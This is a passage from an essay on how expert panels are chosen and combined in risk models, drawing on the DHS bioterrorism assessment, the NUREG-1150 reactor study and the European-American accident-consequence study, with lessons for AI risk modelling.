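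The numbers may also be less meaningful than they look. The Institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then showed the same people the probabilities of various rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 15 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and might be less affected, but nobody had run the experiment on them when Karger gave the interview in 2024. Part of the gap between 3% and 0.38% could therefore come from how people turn a feeling of "very unlikely" into a number.

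### What a mixed panel can gain from discussion

Discussion is most useful when people have misread a question or overlooked a fact. For example, a short conversation could have shown whether respondents to the worm survey were picturing different numbers of criminal groups. But the tournament suggests that discussion won't remove disagreements about how governments or terrorists will behave.

It can also reveal which node people disagree about. Participants in the tournament and the collaboration had similar expectations of AI capabilities but very different expectations of what would follow. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks.

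An analyst shouldn't keep a panel talking until it agrees, or treat a narrower range after discussion as proof of greater accuracy. Karger recommends running the calculation with each group's estimate and checking whether the conclusion changes. If a safeguard would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth, the reduction is 0.3 percentage points on the experts' estimate and 0.038 on the superforecasters'. A cheap safeguard may be worth having in both cases. The decision on an expensive one may depend on whose estimate is right, and decision makers couldn't see that from a single average.

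## The United States bioterrorism risk assessment: attacker intent and secret knowledge

The tournament's participants disagreed most about how governments, companies and societies would behave. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) put numbers on the behaviour of terrorists who hide their plans, which is even harder to predict. A 2004 presidential directive had called for regular assessments of the biological threat to guide spending on defence. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, to produce the first one, a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by risk.

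### Twelve choices by the attacker

The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment used an event tree, a method borrowed from nuclear safety. The tree sets out the steps of an attack in order and branches at each one. Each path through the tree is one complete scenario, and multiplying the conditional probabilities along the path gives that scenario's probability, as in the five-step example.

The tree had 17 stages, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The authorities might detect or stop the attack at five of them, and at the other 12 the attacker made a choice, such as how often to try, what to target and which agent to use. The tree for one agent could in theory have 350 million paths, and experts had to supply thousands of conditional probabilities.

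Accounts differ on who these experts were. The National Academies' chapter reports that most worked for Battelle. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) mentions dozens of specialists in biological weapons. DHS maintains that the probabilities of terrorists' decisions came from the intelligence community.

These accounts may describe different nodes. In briefing slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to critics, Battelle explained that it estimated how often each type of group would start an attack from historical data and intelligence. For the choice of agent, intelligence analysts made a rough ranking, based mainly on familiarity, while Battelle scored the agents' technical characteristics. The model combined the two:

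relative probability of choosing an agent = (analysts' ranking)⁰·⁶ × (technical score)⁰·⁴

Suppose the analysts rate one agent as four times as likely as another, but the second agent's technical score is four times the first's. The formula then makes the first agent 4⁰·⁶ × 0.25⁰·⁴, or about 1.3, times as likely as the second, a near tie that neither group believes. Technical scores are also evidence of what terrorists will choose only if the terrorists know and care about the characteristics being scored.

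Battelle also had to decide whether terrorists choose the target or the agent first. The 2006 model assumed the target, and for 2008 Battelle planned to ask the questions in both orders and combine the answers. But the order shouldn't matter to the result, because

P(target) × P(agent | target) = P(agent) × P(target | agent)

An expert whose answers break this rule has contradicted himself, so asking in both orders is a useful test of experts on intent. Averaging the answers straight away would hide any contradictions.

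### The case against fixed probabilities

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the model. In its 2008 report, *A Call for Change*, the council's committee advised DHS to correct the assessment's faults before basing decisions on it. Its main objection was that an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists can study the defences and look for a gap, whereas a pump in a power station fails at the same rate whatever the engineers believe about it.

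The experts' probabilities were fixed, so if scientists discovered that an agent was far more dangerous than anyone had thought, the model would raise its estimate of deaths but leave the chance of terrorists choosing that agent unchanged. The committee also doubted that experts could give sound probabilities without first working through the attacker's options and the likely result of each, and it saw no evidence that they had done so.

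The committee proposed three kinds of model that calculate the attacker's best choice from the attacker's aims. According to the National Academies, these models assume that attackers want to maximise roughly what the defender wants to minimise. The models still need expert judgement, but experts estimate what attackers want and can do instead of what attackers will choose.

Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, illustrate the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts beforehand would have given one small probability to the choice of target and another to the use of aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This is a weak example because any one plot should have a tiny probability when thousands are possible, and the total risk is the sum over all of them. It is a reason not to judge each scenario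 on its own, but it doesn't show that attackers' choices can't have probabilities.

The committee also thought DHS had asked experts too many questions by requesting a range around each probability when a single number would do. If an expert thinks the chance of a choice is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the overall chance is 20%. DHS replied that the ranges show decision makers how uncertain the estimates are. Single numbers can also give the wrong result when uncertainties at different nodes are linked. If two nodes are equally likely to be both 10% or both 30%, the average product is (0.01 + 0.09) ÷ 2, or 5%, while multiplying the averages gives 4%.

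### The defence of expert estimates

DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their numbers. It also objected that the committee's models assume terrorists know which choices would do the most harm. The government can't always predict the consequences of an attack even with elaborate computer models, so terrorists are unlikely to do better. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* the consequences would be, and DHS said nobody had any.

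DHS also commissioned a poll of seven prominent risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that event trees and probabilities are useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to supplement them with other methods. But the seven weren't necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so their answers support the general approach, not DHS's use of it.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues gave the fullest defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They were not neutral, since Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS, and Ezell and another co-author, von Winterfeldt, had reported on the poll. They argue that the probability of an attack expresses what the defender believes, given the evidence and the current defences. If the defences change, analysts can re-estimate it.

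They also point out that intelligence agencies make such judgements anyway, in words that readers misunderstand. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of its authors, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department assumed a much lower chance. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had used a number, they would have discovered the disagreement before the estimate went out.

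### What the attacker knows

Brown, who had been on the committee, and Cox replied to Ezell and colleagues in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They note that a published estimate can change the behavior it predicts. Terrorists might avoid the attacks that the defender ranks as most likely, which would make the ranking wrong, or use the ranking to choose an attack, which would make it come true.

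Secrecy would prevent this, but the attacker may still know things that the defender doesn't. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker chooses between plan A, which everyone thinks has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Success against an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. An attacker who knows no more than the defender will choose B. An attacker who can find out in advance whether B would work will choose it 60% of the time and otherwise fall back on A. The expected deaths are:

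| Defence | Attacker knows no more than the defender | Attacker can find out whether B would work |
|---|---|---|
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the original estimates leave out. Brown and Cox recommend a defence that works reasonably well whatever the attacker can learn. The defender could also add a node for the chance that the attacker can do this research. With the figures above, it is better to protect both targets if that chance exceeds 62.5%, and only B otherwise. An expert who couldn't estimate the chance precisely might still be able to judge whether it exceeds 62.5%.

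So the example shows that the model lacked a node. It doesn't rule out assigning probabilities to human choices, and Brown and Cox themselves say that expert probabilities as such aren't the problem. Their second reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), adds that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. This is true, but the same ignorance would affect the committee's models, which require information about what the attacker believes.

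Ezell and colleagues are therefore right that a probability can express a defender's beliefs about an adversary, and the committee is right that a fixed probability can't show what a new defence would achieve. An analyst can accommodate both points by asking experts how likely the attacker is to make each choice under each set of defences. The same applies to AI safeguards. If one company's AI system starts refusing to help, some attackers will give up and others will switch to a different system. A model with a fixed probability of using the first system would count both groups as stopped.

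### Rankings need less from experts on intent

DHS reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total. The committee objected that these shares would stay the same even if better detection and emergency response cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds. DHS answered that officials in the White House and in DHS itself had asked for relative risks.

Ranking the agents avoids part of the problem of intent. The order stays the same whether terrorists attempt an attack once a decade or once a century, as long as the mix of attackers and their choices doesn't change. Ezell and colleagues also say that experts find relative judgements easier, such as which of two kinds of attack is more likely. But a ranking doesn't show how much to spend on defence, or whether an AI system adds more risk than a company or regulator will accept. AI risk models therefore usually need the absolute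 frequency, which experts find hardest to judge.

### Who knows about intent

"Intent" covers several questions, and different people are likely to be best at answering each. The following division is a reasonable starting point:

| Question | Who to ask first | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups want to cause mass harm now, and what are they planning? | Intelligence analysts | Knowledge of whether the plans would work |
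| How often do people of a given background turn to mass violence, and how long do they persist? | Terrorism scholars and criminologists | Cases involving biology or AI |
| Would a particular government use or release such a weapon? | Regional specialists | Practice with probabilities |
| Will a defined kind of attack happen in the next year or two? | Superforecasters | Secret information |

The worm survey's respondents disagreed widely about how willing states are to release worms. A specialist on the Russian or North Korean leadership would have known more about how those governments weigh the risk of retaliation.

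Experts on intent also need to talk to scientists, because what attackers try depends partly on what they think they can do. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* finds that US intelligence analysts working on biological threats have only limited, ad hoc contact with science advisers. It also criticises many assessments for concentrating on narrow technical details and giving too little attention to the social factors that shape terrorism. A panel of only biologists would tend to make the same mistake.

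Specialists in biological weapons also disagree widely with one another, as Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) found in their Delphi study, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*.

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* reports a similar spread even among a small group of experts who rated the same four research projects for the danger of misuse. For two of the projects, the ratings spanned four points of a five-point scale. The overall rating combined the harm that misuse could do with the likelihood that someone would misuse the work. Two experts who agreed about the biology could therefore still give very different ratings because they disagreed about what people were likely to do with it. An analyst should separate the two judgements, so that a biologist can assess the harm and a terrorism scholar can assess the likelihood of misuse.

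Some evidence suggests that generalists and specialists think alike about particular attackers. Williams reports that superforecasters and biological risk experts in the Persuasion Tournament gave fairly similar estimates for attacks by states, attacks by other groups, and laboratory escapes. Many doubted that biological weapons are useful to anyone, because they are hard to aim and other weapons are available.

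The participants disagreed about which past events to count. Some included attempts and suspected uses, but most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which usually gave a historical rate of zero. That choice is defensible when forecasting deaths, but for a node about intent it ignores the best evidence, since a failed plot shows that someone wanted to attack. With separate nodes for attempts and for success, an analyst could use failed plots in the first and the low success rate in the second.

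### Does secret information help?

Analysts with security clearance can see intercepted messages and reports from informants, but this access may not help them much in predicting attacks. The best-known evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. According to a widely repeated claim, the best amateur forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with classified information.

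Critics later pointed out that this comparison was between groups rather than individuals. It set the tournament's best method of combining many people's forecasts against the prices in a prediction market where analysts traded on the outcomes of events. When they compared the analysts' market with a similar one for the amateurs, the two did about equally well. Much of the supposed advantage may therefore have come from how the organisers combined the forecasts.

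Even a tie is notable if one side had secret information. But the tournament's questions covered general world affairs, on which public sources are often good. Secret information is probably more useful for judging whether a particular group has begun looking for biological material, since the group will try to keep that out of the news. The tournament is a reason for including generalists on a panel about intent, but not for leaving out cleared analysts.

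Brown and Cox also cite earlier research by Tetlock as evidence that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and combatants slightly worse than random guessing would. This is too pessimistic for forecasters in general, because superforecasters have a better record on geopolitical questions a year or two ahead. But mass-casualty terrorism is too rare for anyone to have a comparable record of predicting it.

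The few old forecasts that can be checked suggest that security experts overestimated the danger. In a survey published by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005, experts put the chance of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction within five years as high as 50%, according to a thesis quoted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024). They considered a radiological device the greatest risk. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) reports that a US commission thought a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was very likely by the end of 2013, and that a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one.

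No terrorist carried out a nuclear attack or a biological attack with mass casualties in those years. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in bombs, so whether the 2005 forecast came true depends on which weapons count. One or two forecasts can't show that a 50% probability was wrong, but they are a reason to ask experts on intent for many short-term, exactly defined predictions. Seed questions could cover arrests, convictions and the number of plots that governments disclose in the next year.

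### Recruiting people who can't explain their answers

Some experts on attacker intent can't reveal their evidence because it is classified. Some biologists shouldn't describe their reasoning because it could help an attacker. An analyst who excludes both groups loses much of the relevant knowledge. There are several ways to include them safely.

One option is a cleared panel, whose members can all see and discuss the same secret material. Such panels tend to be small and to draw on a few institutions, as in the 2006 assessment. Battelle told the committee that later work would use a much wider pool of experts.

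Another is a closed survey, which the Persuasion Tournament's organisers used for the pathogen questions they had kept out of the main event. They ran it before and after the tournament and asked for no written reasons. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biological risk experts answered the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and 7 experts answered the second. The organisers also kept participants' institutions confidential.

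The groups disagreed very widely, but the surveys did not let them explain why. In the final survey, the median biological risk expert put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at about 1%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Yet the groups had roughly agreed about the specific kinds of attack. Williams suggests that some participants hadn't considered how their answers to different questions fit together, or that the experts had other routes to disaster in mind. Written reasons might have shown which explanation was right, but they might also have described those routes.

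A safer compromise is to ask experts about outcomes instead of methods. An analyst can ask for the chance that a group with stated skills and money succeeds within a year, and then ask which broad stage is most likely to stop the group. The answers show where experts disagree and give an attacker little help.

AI companies have used government experts in a similar way. In 2024 and 2025, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and helped the company build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The US and British governments' AI testing institutes have also run biological tests on models before release. Government specialists can tell a company whether an answer is dangerous without giving all their reasons. The judges who rate attack plans in Righetti's bioterrorism model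 would have the same role, because readers need to know only whether a plan passed.

Organisers who fear hazardous discussion may also exclude experts they need. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and diverging threats* describes a Delphi study of biosecurity experts from German-speaking countries. The organisers chose not to invite specialists in the technologies because they were concerned about how these specialists might contribute to discussions of biosecurity. They later thought that an expert on AI, particularly on AI tools for biological design, might have helped. They could have asked that expert a few narrow questions about what the tools can do without opening a general discussion of misuse.

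### The price of secrecy

The main drawback of all these arrangements is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. In the dispute over the 2006 assessment, DHS accused the committee of reviewing the wrong model of how disease spreads, one planned for 2008, and of finding mathematical errors that weren't there. It admitted one mistake in a formula but said this had no effect on the ranking. The scientists who reviewed the committee's report before publication couldn't settle these points because they had no access to the classified assessment. DHS promised that later editions would adopt the recommendations it considered credible, but the public can't easily judge how well it did so.

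Organisers can publish more than a median without revealing secrets. Readers need the exact question, the assumptions about defences, the number of experts from each field and the range of their answers. If a panel is very small, readers might be able to identify someone even from the range, so organisers may have to combine answers from several fields.

The organisers can also measure how much the secret information affects the estimates. Newly cleared experts could answer each question first from public sources and again after reading the classified file. If the median estimate for a terrorist group's intent rose from 1% to 5%, the organisers could publish both figures and keep the file secret. Readers still couldn't check whether the experts had interpreted the file correctly, but they would know that most of the final estimate depended on it.

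## A reactor accident model divided among specialist panels (NUREG-1150, 1990)

The event tree method used in the bioterrorism assessment came from nuclear safety. Engineers in that field need almost as many kinds of expert, even though they don't have to guess what an enemy wants. A serious reactor accident may begin with a power cut or a failed valve, continue with fuel melting through the steel reactor vessel, and end with radioactive material drifting over nearby towns.

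In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out to estimate this risk for five American power stations: Surry, Sequoyah, Peach Bottom, Grand Gulf and Zion. Engineers usually call the final study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), by its report number, NUREG-1150. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, directed most of the analysis. Panels of specialists answered the hardest questions, and no panel estimated the total risk.

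### Seven panels

The second volume of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* lists seven panels of 3 to 10 experts each. An "issue" was a question or set of related questions that a panel had to answer. The containment is the strong building around the reactor, and the source term is the amount and timing of the radioactive material that escapes.

| Panel | Example of what it estimated | Experts | Issues |
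|---|---|---|---|
| Accident frequency | How often certain valves fail | between 3 and 10 | 5 |
| Pump seals | How often the cooling pumps' seals leak, and how badly | 3 | 1 |
| In-vessel events | How much hydrogen forms as the fuel melts | 9 | 6 |
| Containment loads | The pressure rise when fuel breaks out of the vessel | between 3 and 10 | 7 |
| Molten core and containment | Whether molten fuel melts through the containment's steel shell | between 3 and 10 | 2 |
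| Structural response | The pressure at which the containment fails | 10 | 8 |
| Source term | The share of each radioactive material that escapes | 9 | 8 |

Sandia published the panels' answers in the series *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*. Harper, Breeding and colleagues (1990) cover the in-vessel panel, Harper, Breeding and colleagues (1992) the source-term panel, and Breeding, Harper and colleagues (1992) the structural panel. These reports often count one question about two buildings as two issues, so their totals are higher than those in the Commission's summary.

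Fewer experts estimated each quantity than sat on the panel. Only three of the ten structural experts estimated the pressure at which Zion's containment would fail, and four did so for Surry. One consultant, Peter Bieniarz, sat on both the in-vessel and source-term panels. A shared member can explain one panel's assumptions to the other, but also brings the same biases to both.

To find experts, the organisers asked utilities, manufacturers, laboratories and regulators for nominations. They wanted people with publications or practical experience, from varied backgrounds, and without a stake in the findings. Breeding and colleagues admit that they couldn't meet every criterion for every expert. Sandia's own staff took three of the ten seats on the structural panel, two of the nine on the source-term panel and one on the in-vessel panel. The in-vessel panel also included one employee from the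 Commission and one from Westinghouse, which builds reactors. AI risk modellers face the same difficulty, because many of the people who know most about leading AI systems work for the companies that sell them.

### Which questions went to a panel

The model had far too many uncertain quantities for the panels to handle. The project staff listed an issue if it could greatly change the estimated risk, if reactor specialists were arguing about it, if the study's first draft had treated it poorly, or if its answer was very uncertain. Each panel then reviewed the list and could add or remove issues.

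Project staff and specialists at national laboratories estimated the less important quantities, using similar techniques. The analysts used plant records for many equipment failures. For the effects on health and land, the only uncertainty they included was variation in the weather, because they didn't have time in the schedule to include the rest.

This is a sensible way to allocate experts' time. In a simple chain of probabilities, a node that could plausibly be 100 times higher or lower adds much more uncertainty to the result than one that is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, regardless of which has the larger best estimate. An AI risk model with tens of parameters may need panels for only a few of them.

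### The ten steps

The first two steps were choosing the issues and choosing the experts. The third was half a day of training in probability. The experts practised on 16 questions and returned the next morning to discuss their answers. Most found that their ranges had been too narrow.

In the fourth step, staff presented each issue and suggested how to break it into parts. They usually left out probabilities so that the experts wouldn't anchor on them.

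In the fifth step, the experts spent one to four months preparing their own analyses. Some ran new calculations or replaced the suggested breakdown. In the sixth step, the experts met and explained their methods to one another. Unlike participants in a Delphi study, they did not share their numbers, because people tend to conform to a group.

In the seventh step, each expert had a private interview of about two hours, typically with one specialist in probability and one in the technical subject. Detlof von Winterfeldt, who later co-wrote the defence of the bioterrorism assessment, was one of the interviewers. In the eighth step, staff put the answers into a common form and averaged them, giving each expert equal weight. The experts checked the write-ups in the ninth step, and in the tenth the staff documented each expert's reasoning under labels such as "Expert A".

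### A boundary measured in units of pressure

When molten fuel breaks out of the reactor vessel, steam and hot gas can sharply raise the pressure in the containment building. The loads panel estimated how high the pressure would go, and the structural panel estimated how much pressure the building could withstand. The model could then calculate the chance that the pressure would exceed the building's strength, so neither panel had to estimate the chance of failure.

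Suppose the loads panel expects 0.6 megapascals, about six times atmospheric pressure, and the structural panel expects the building to fail at 0.9. Suppose also that both estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that they are independent. The safety margin is the strength minus the load:

average margin = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

standard deviation of the margin = √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21

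The building fails if the margin is below zero, which is 1.41 standard deviations below its average and has a probability of about 8%. The load is invented, but the strength is realistic. The structural panel's combined estimate for Zion had a median of 133 pounds per square inch (0.92 megapascals), nearly three times the building's design pressure, and a 90% range of 0.65 to 1.17 megapascals.

Panels need to pass on whole distributions. If they had passed on only their best guesses, the model would have compared 0.6 with 0.9 and calculated no chance of the building failing. With the same best guesses and standard deviations of 0.3 for both, the chance of failure would be 24%.

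Independence also needs checking, because hotter accidents might both raise the pressure and weaken the building. High loads would then tend to coincide with low strengths, and a correlation of −0.5 between the two would raise the 8% to 12%. The three experts on Zion considered this and decided that the steel lining would stay too cool to lose strength. They also agreed that the pressure would rise slowly enough, over a few seconds or more, that its speed would not matter.

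The boundary works well because both panels mean the same thing by a megapascal. "Usable help" from an AI system has no such unit, but some steps in a cyberattack can be measured in days. For a newly published software flaw, exploit developers could estimate how many days attackers need to build a working attack, and system administrators could estimate how many days organisations take to install the fix. The model would then calculate the chance that the attackers finish first. AI may speed up both sides, so each panel would need to give a separate estimate for each level of AI capability.

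The structural panel's results also fed into the source-term estimates, but linking the two took more work. The estimates depended on the size of the hole, since a small leak releases material more slowly than a rupture. The staff first defined a rupture as a hole of more than one square foot, which they thought would let the pressure out within two hours. They later found that in a large containment like Zion's, a hole of 0.3 to 0.5 square feet would do so, even though their definition classed it as a leak. They asked the experts to reconsider, and some changed their answers. In the final estimate for Zion, a leak accounted for 48% of the probability, a rupture for 23% and a catastrophic rupture for 29%.

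The experts also disagreed about where Zion's building would fail. Two focused on the middle of the cylindrical wall, while the third thought a break at the base was also possible. A break at the base would release material below ground, so the staff treated ruptures in the two places separately in the source-term analysis. The earthquake hazard studies discussed below show what happens when nobody settles such definitions in time.

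### How each panel knew what to assume

The analysts modeled the accident as an event tree, whose earlier branches defined the cases for each panel. For example, the loads panel estimated the pressure at Surry separately for accidents with and without the building's water sprays working, so it didn't need to know how likely the sprays were to work.

An earlier event could also determine which case applied. The in-vessel panel estimated the chance that heat would burst a large pipe before the fuel melted through the vessel. A burst pipe lets the pressure out of the vessel, so the fuel escapes less violently. Suppose the pipe bursts first in 70% of accidents, and the containment then has a 1% chance of failing, against 8% if the vessel is still at high pressure. The overall chance of failure is:

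(0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 8%) = 3.1%

The written description of each issue included the conditions that other issues imposed on it, and staff briefed some panels on what others had found. The whole calculation then had this form, summed over every possible path:

risk = frequency of the first fault × P(damage state | first fault) × P(accident type | damage state) × P(release group | accident type) × expected harm from that release

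Each group served as an interface variable. The analysts sorted accidents into about 20 damage states, then into hundreds or thousands of accident types, and finally into about 50 release groups. They grouped accidents that the next part of the analysis could treat the same way. For example, releases went into the same group if they had similar potential to cause early deaths and later cancers and gave similar warning. This keeps the boundaries between steps simple, but it works only if the group contains all the information the next step requires. If two accidents in one group would lead to different releases, the model can't represent that difference.

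Combining a few conditions quickly produces many cases. To estimate the release when molten fuel attacks concrete, the source-term panel had 20 cases: five power stations, each with a wet or dry cavity under the reactor and high or low zirconium content in the melt. Some experts preferred their own cases, and the staff then had to reconcile these with the others. If the differences between cases were small compared with the differences between experts, the staff merged the cases. If an expert had skipped a case and had nothing similar, the staff used the average of the other experts' answers. Breeding and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging makes the experts look more united than they were, and say the staff did it as little as possible. Agreeing on the cases before the interviews would have avoided much of this work.

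### Equal weights

The Commission gave experts equal weight because many studies had found that this simple method performs best, and because it wanted to preserve the range of opinion. The estimates for Zion show how much can depend on that choice. The experts gave these probabilities that the building would already have failed by the time the pressure reached a given level:

| Pressure (pounds per square inch) | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
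|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| 110 | 2% | 30% | 0% | 11% |
| 130 | 42% | 52% | 26% | 40% |
| 140 | 90% | 63% | 100% | 84% |

The three experts broadly agree near the middle of the range. At 110 pounds, the average is 11%, but it would be 1% without Expert B. Expert C was certain that the building would fail between 128 and 137 pounds, a very narrow range for a building that nobody had tested to destruction. Expert B may have been the only one to allow properly for ignorance, or may have been too vague.

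The study's training for experts included questions with known answers, but the staff didn't use the results to weight anyone's judgments, whereas the European–American study in the next case scored its experts. When three people judge an issue, one person's caution can change the estimated chance of an unlikely failure tenfold. Breeding and colleagues publish the individual answers, so readers can see where this happened.

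### Two drafts and their critics

The Commission's previous assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, lacked a comprehensive analysis of uncertainty. The Lewis committee criticised that study in 1978, and the Kouts committee reviewed the first draft of NUREG-1150 in 1987. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the new elicitation process as a response to both. Harper and colleagues also list criticism of the draft's use of experts among the reasons for the ten steps. The main change was a formal procedure that recorded each expert's reasoning, so that an outsider could trace a number back to its source.

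The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a second draft in 1989. A special NRC committee of American and international specialists reviewed its methods, data and conclusions, and the American Nuclear Society ran a separate review. According to the NRC, both groups were generally positive and recommended publishing a final version without major reanalysis. They evidently didn't think the choice of experts or the equal weights required repeating the work. But the reviewers could judge only the method and the reasoning, because no accident at any of the five power stations had tested the estimates.

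### What a divided model costs in time

The structural panel first met from 30 November to 2 December 1987 and last met from 15 to 21 January 1988. If all ten experts attended every day, these two meetings took 100 expert-days for eight issues, or about 12 expert-days per issue. The total excludes preparation between the meetings and the work of trainers, interviewers and project staff.

Even so, the elicitation was quick compared with the rest of the study. Almost four years passed between the first draft in February 1987 and the final report in December 1990, and the structural panel's full report didn't appear until March 1992. AI systems would change several times over such a period, so a panel's estimate of what an AI system can do would be useless by the end, though its estimate of how long would-be attackers persist might still hold.

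Dividing the model makes it easier to replace only the outdated parts. The Commission's analysts automated the final calculation, so they could change one part and recalculate the whole risk efficiently. An AI risk model built this way could take new capability estimates after each major release and keep the answers from the other panels. Those panels would need to answer in advance for several levels of capability, including levels no AI system had yet reached.

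## Eight panels and their seed questions: the European–American study of accident consequences

NUREG-1150's panels covered a reactor accident only up to the release of radioactive material. When the analysts modeled how the plume then drifts, settles on the ground and enters people's food, they accounted only for uncertainty about the weather. In 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission began a joint project to address the other uncertainties.

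Each commission had a computer code for calculating the consequences of a release, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe. Earlier uncertainty analyses had relied mainly on the codes' own developers for the ranges, even though the calculations draw on fields from meteorology to cancer research. Goossens, Harper and colleagues (2000), in *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*, list the eight specialist panels that took over this work:

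| Panel | Experts | Questions | Example of what it estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 8 | 77 | How concentrated the plume is at a given distance |
| Deposition | 8 | 87 | How fast iodine settles on a meadow |
| Deposited material and external doses | 10 | 505 | The dose rate one metre above a contaminated lawn |
| Food chain: animals | 9 | 80 | How much of the caesium a cow eats reaches its milk |
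| Food chain: soil and plants | 6 | 244 | How much strontium grain takes up from the soil |
| Internal dosimetry | 9 | 332 | The dose to the lungs from inhaled plutonium |
| Early health effects | 10 | 489 | The dose that kills half of the people exposed |
| Late health effects | 10 | 106 | Cancer deaths over a lifetime after a given dose |

That makes 1,920 questions. Two people sat on two panels each, so 68 experts filled the 70 places. The organisers built on the procedure from NUREG-1150, with training, private interviews and written reasons. They first tested the questions on experts in each field to check that the wording was clear and the workload manageable. They also asked seed questions so they could weight the experts by performance.

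### Asking only about things that someone could measure

The organisers asked only about physical quantities that someone could, at least hypothetically, measure in an experiment. Many of the codes' inputs are not like that. Gregory and Harper, of Sandia National Laboratories, give the spread of the plume as an example. Both codes calculate its sideways spread σ at a distance x from the source as

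σ = a × xᵇ

where a and b are constants. Nobody can measure a or b directly, and a meteorologist may not think the formula is right. The panel therefore estimated the spread itself at several distances, and the analysts worked out which values of a and b would reproduce the answers.

Suppose one expert expects the plume to spread 100 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre and 800 metres at 10 kilometres. Then b is 0.90 and a is 0.20. A second expert also expects 100 metres at 1 kilometre, but only 500 metres at 10 kilometres. Then b is 0.70 and a is 0.80, four times the first expert's value. An analyst who combined the first expert's b with the second expert's a would get a spread of about 410 metres at 1 kilometre, which neither expert believes. The values of a and b must therefore stay correlated when a computer draws them at random. Goossens and colleagues derived such correlations either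 directly from the experts or as part of the conversion, which they call probabilistic inversion.

The early health panel worked the same way. Its members estimated the doses that would harm or kill 10%, 50% and 90% of the people exposed, and the analysts used the answers to calculate how steep the codes' dose curve should be.

This rule let a single panel serve two codes with different formulas. Goossens and colleagues add that the experts didn't have to know the codes or believe in their models. The experts' answers could also show where they disagreed with the models. In moderately stable weather, both codes' values for the plume's spread fell in the lower half of the panel's combined range, so the codes assumed a narrower plume than the panel's median.

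### Joining the panels' answers

The rule also protected the links between panels, because each panel could estimate the effect of one unit of the quantity before it. The external dose panel considered a lawn with one becquerel of caesium (one radioactive decay per second) on each square metre. The late health panel considered 100 million people, each receiving a dose of one gray. Neither panel needed to know how large the release was or how bad the other experts thought the accident would be.

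For example, the deposition panel's combined median for the speed at which iodine settles on a meadow was 1.22 centimetres per second in a wind of 5 metres per second. Suppose the dispersion panel's answers imply an exposure of one million becquerel-seconds per cubic metre, which is the concentration in the air multiplied by how long it lasts. The deposit is then:

1,000,000 × 0.0122 = 12,200 becquerels per square metre

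The seconds cancel, leaving the result in the unit the external dose panel started from. A vaguer link, such as "heavily contaminated" air, would have had the same problem as "usable help".

A clear question can still have a very uncertain answer. The panel's 90% range for the settling speed ran from 0.0095 to 20.8 centimetres per second, so the deposit in this example could be anywhere from 95 to 208,000 becquerels per square metre. Goossens and Cooke's *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* reports 90% ranges that span a factor of two for the dose that kills half of the people exposed and a factor of about a million for lifetime deaths from thyroid cancer.

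Panels can use matching units and still make inconsistent assumptions. The size of a particle affects both how fast it settles and how far it gets into the lungs. If the deposition panel pictured one size and the dosimetry panel another, the result would be wrong even though all the units cancelled. The organisers reduced this risk by stating conditions such as particle size, chemical form and wind speed in the questions. They also told the experts which influences to allow for. Deposition experts, for instance, had to include the effects of chemical reactions but could assume that rain was falling over the whole area.

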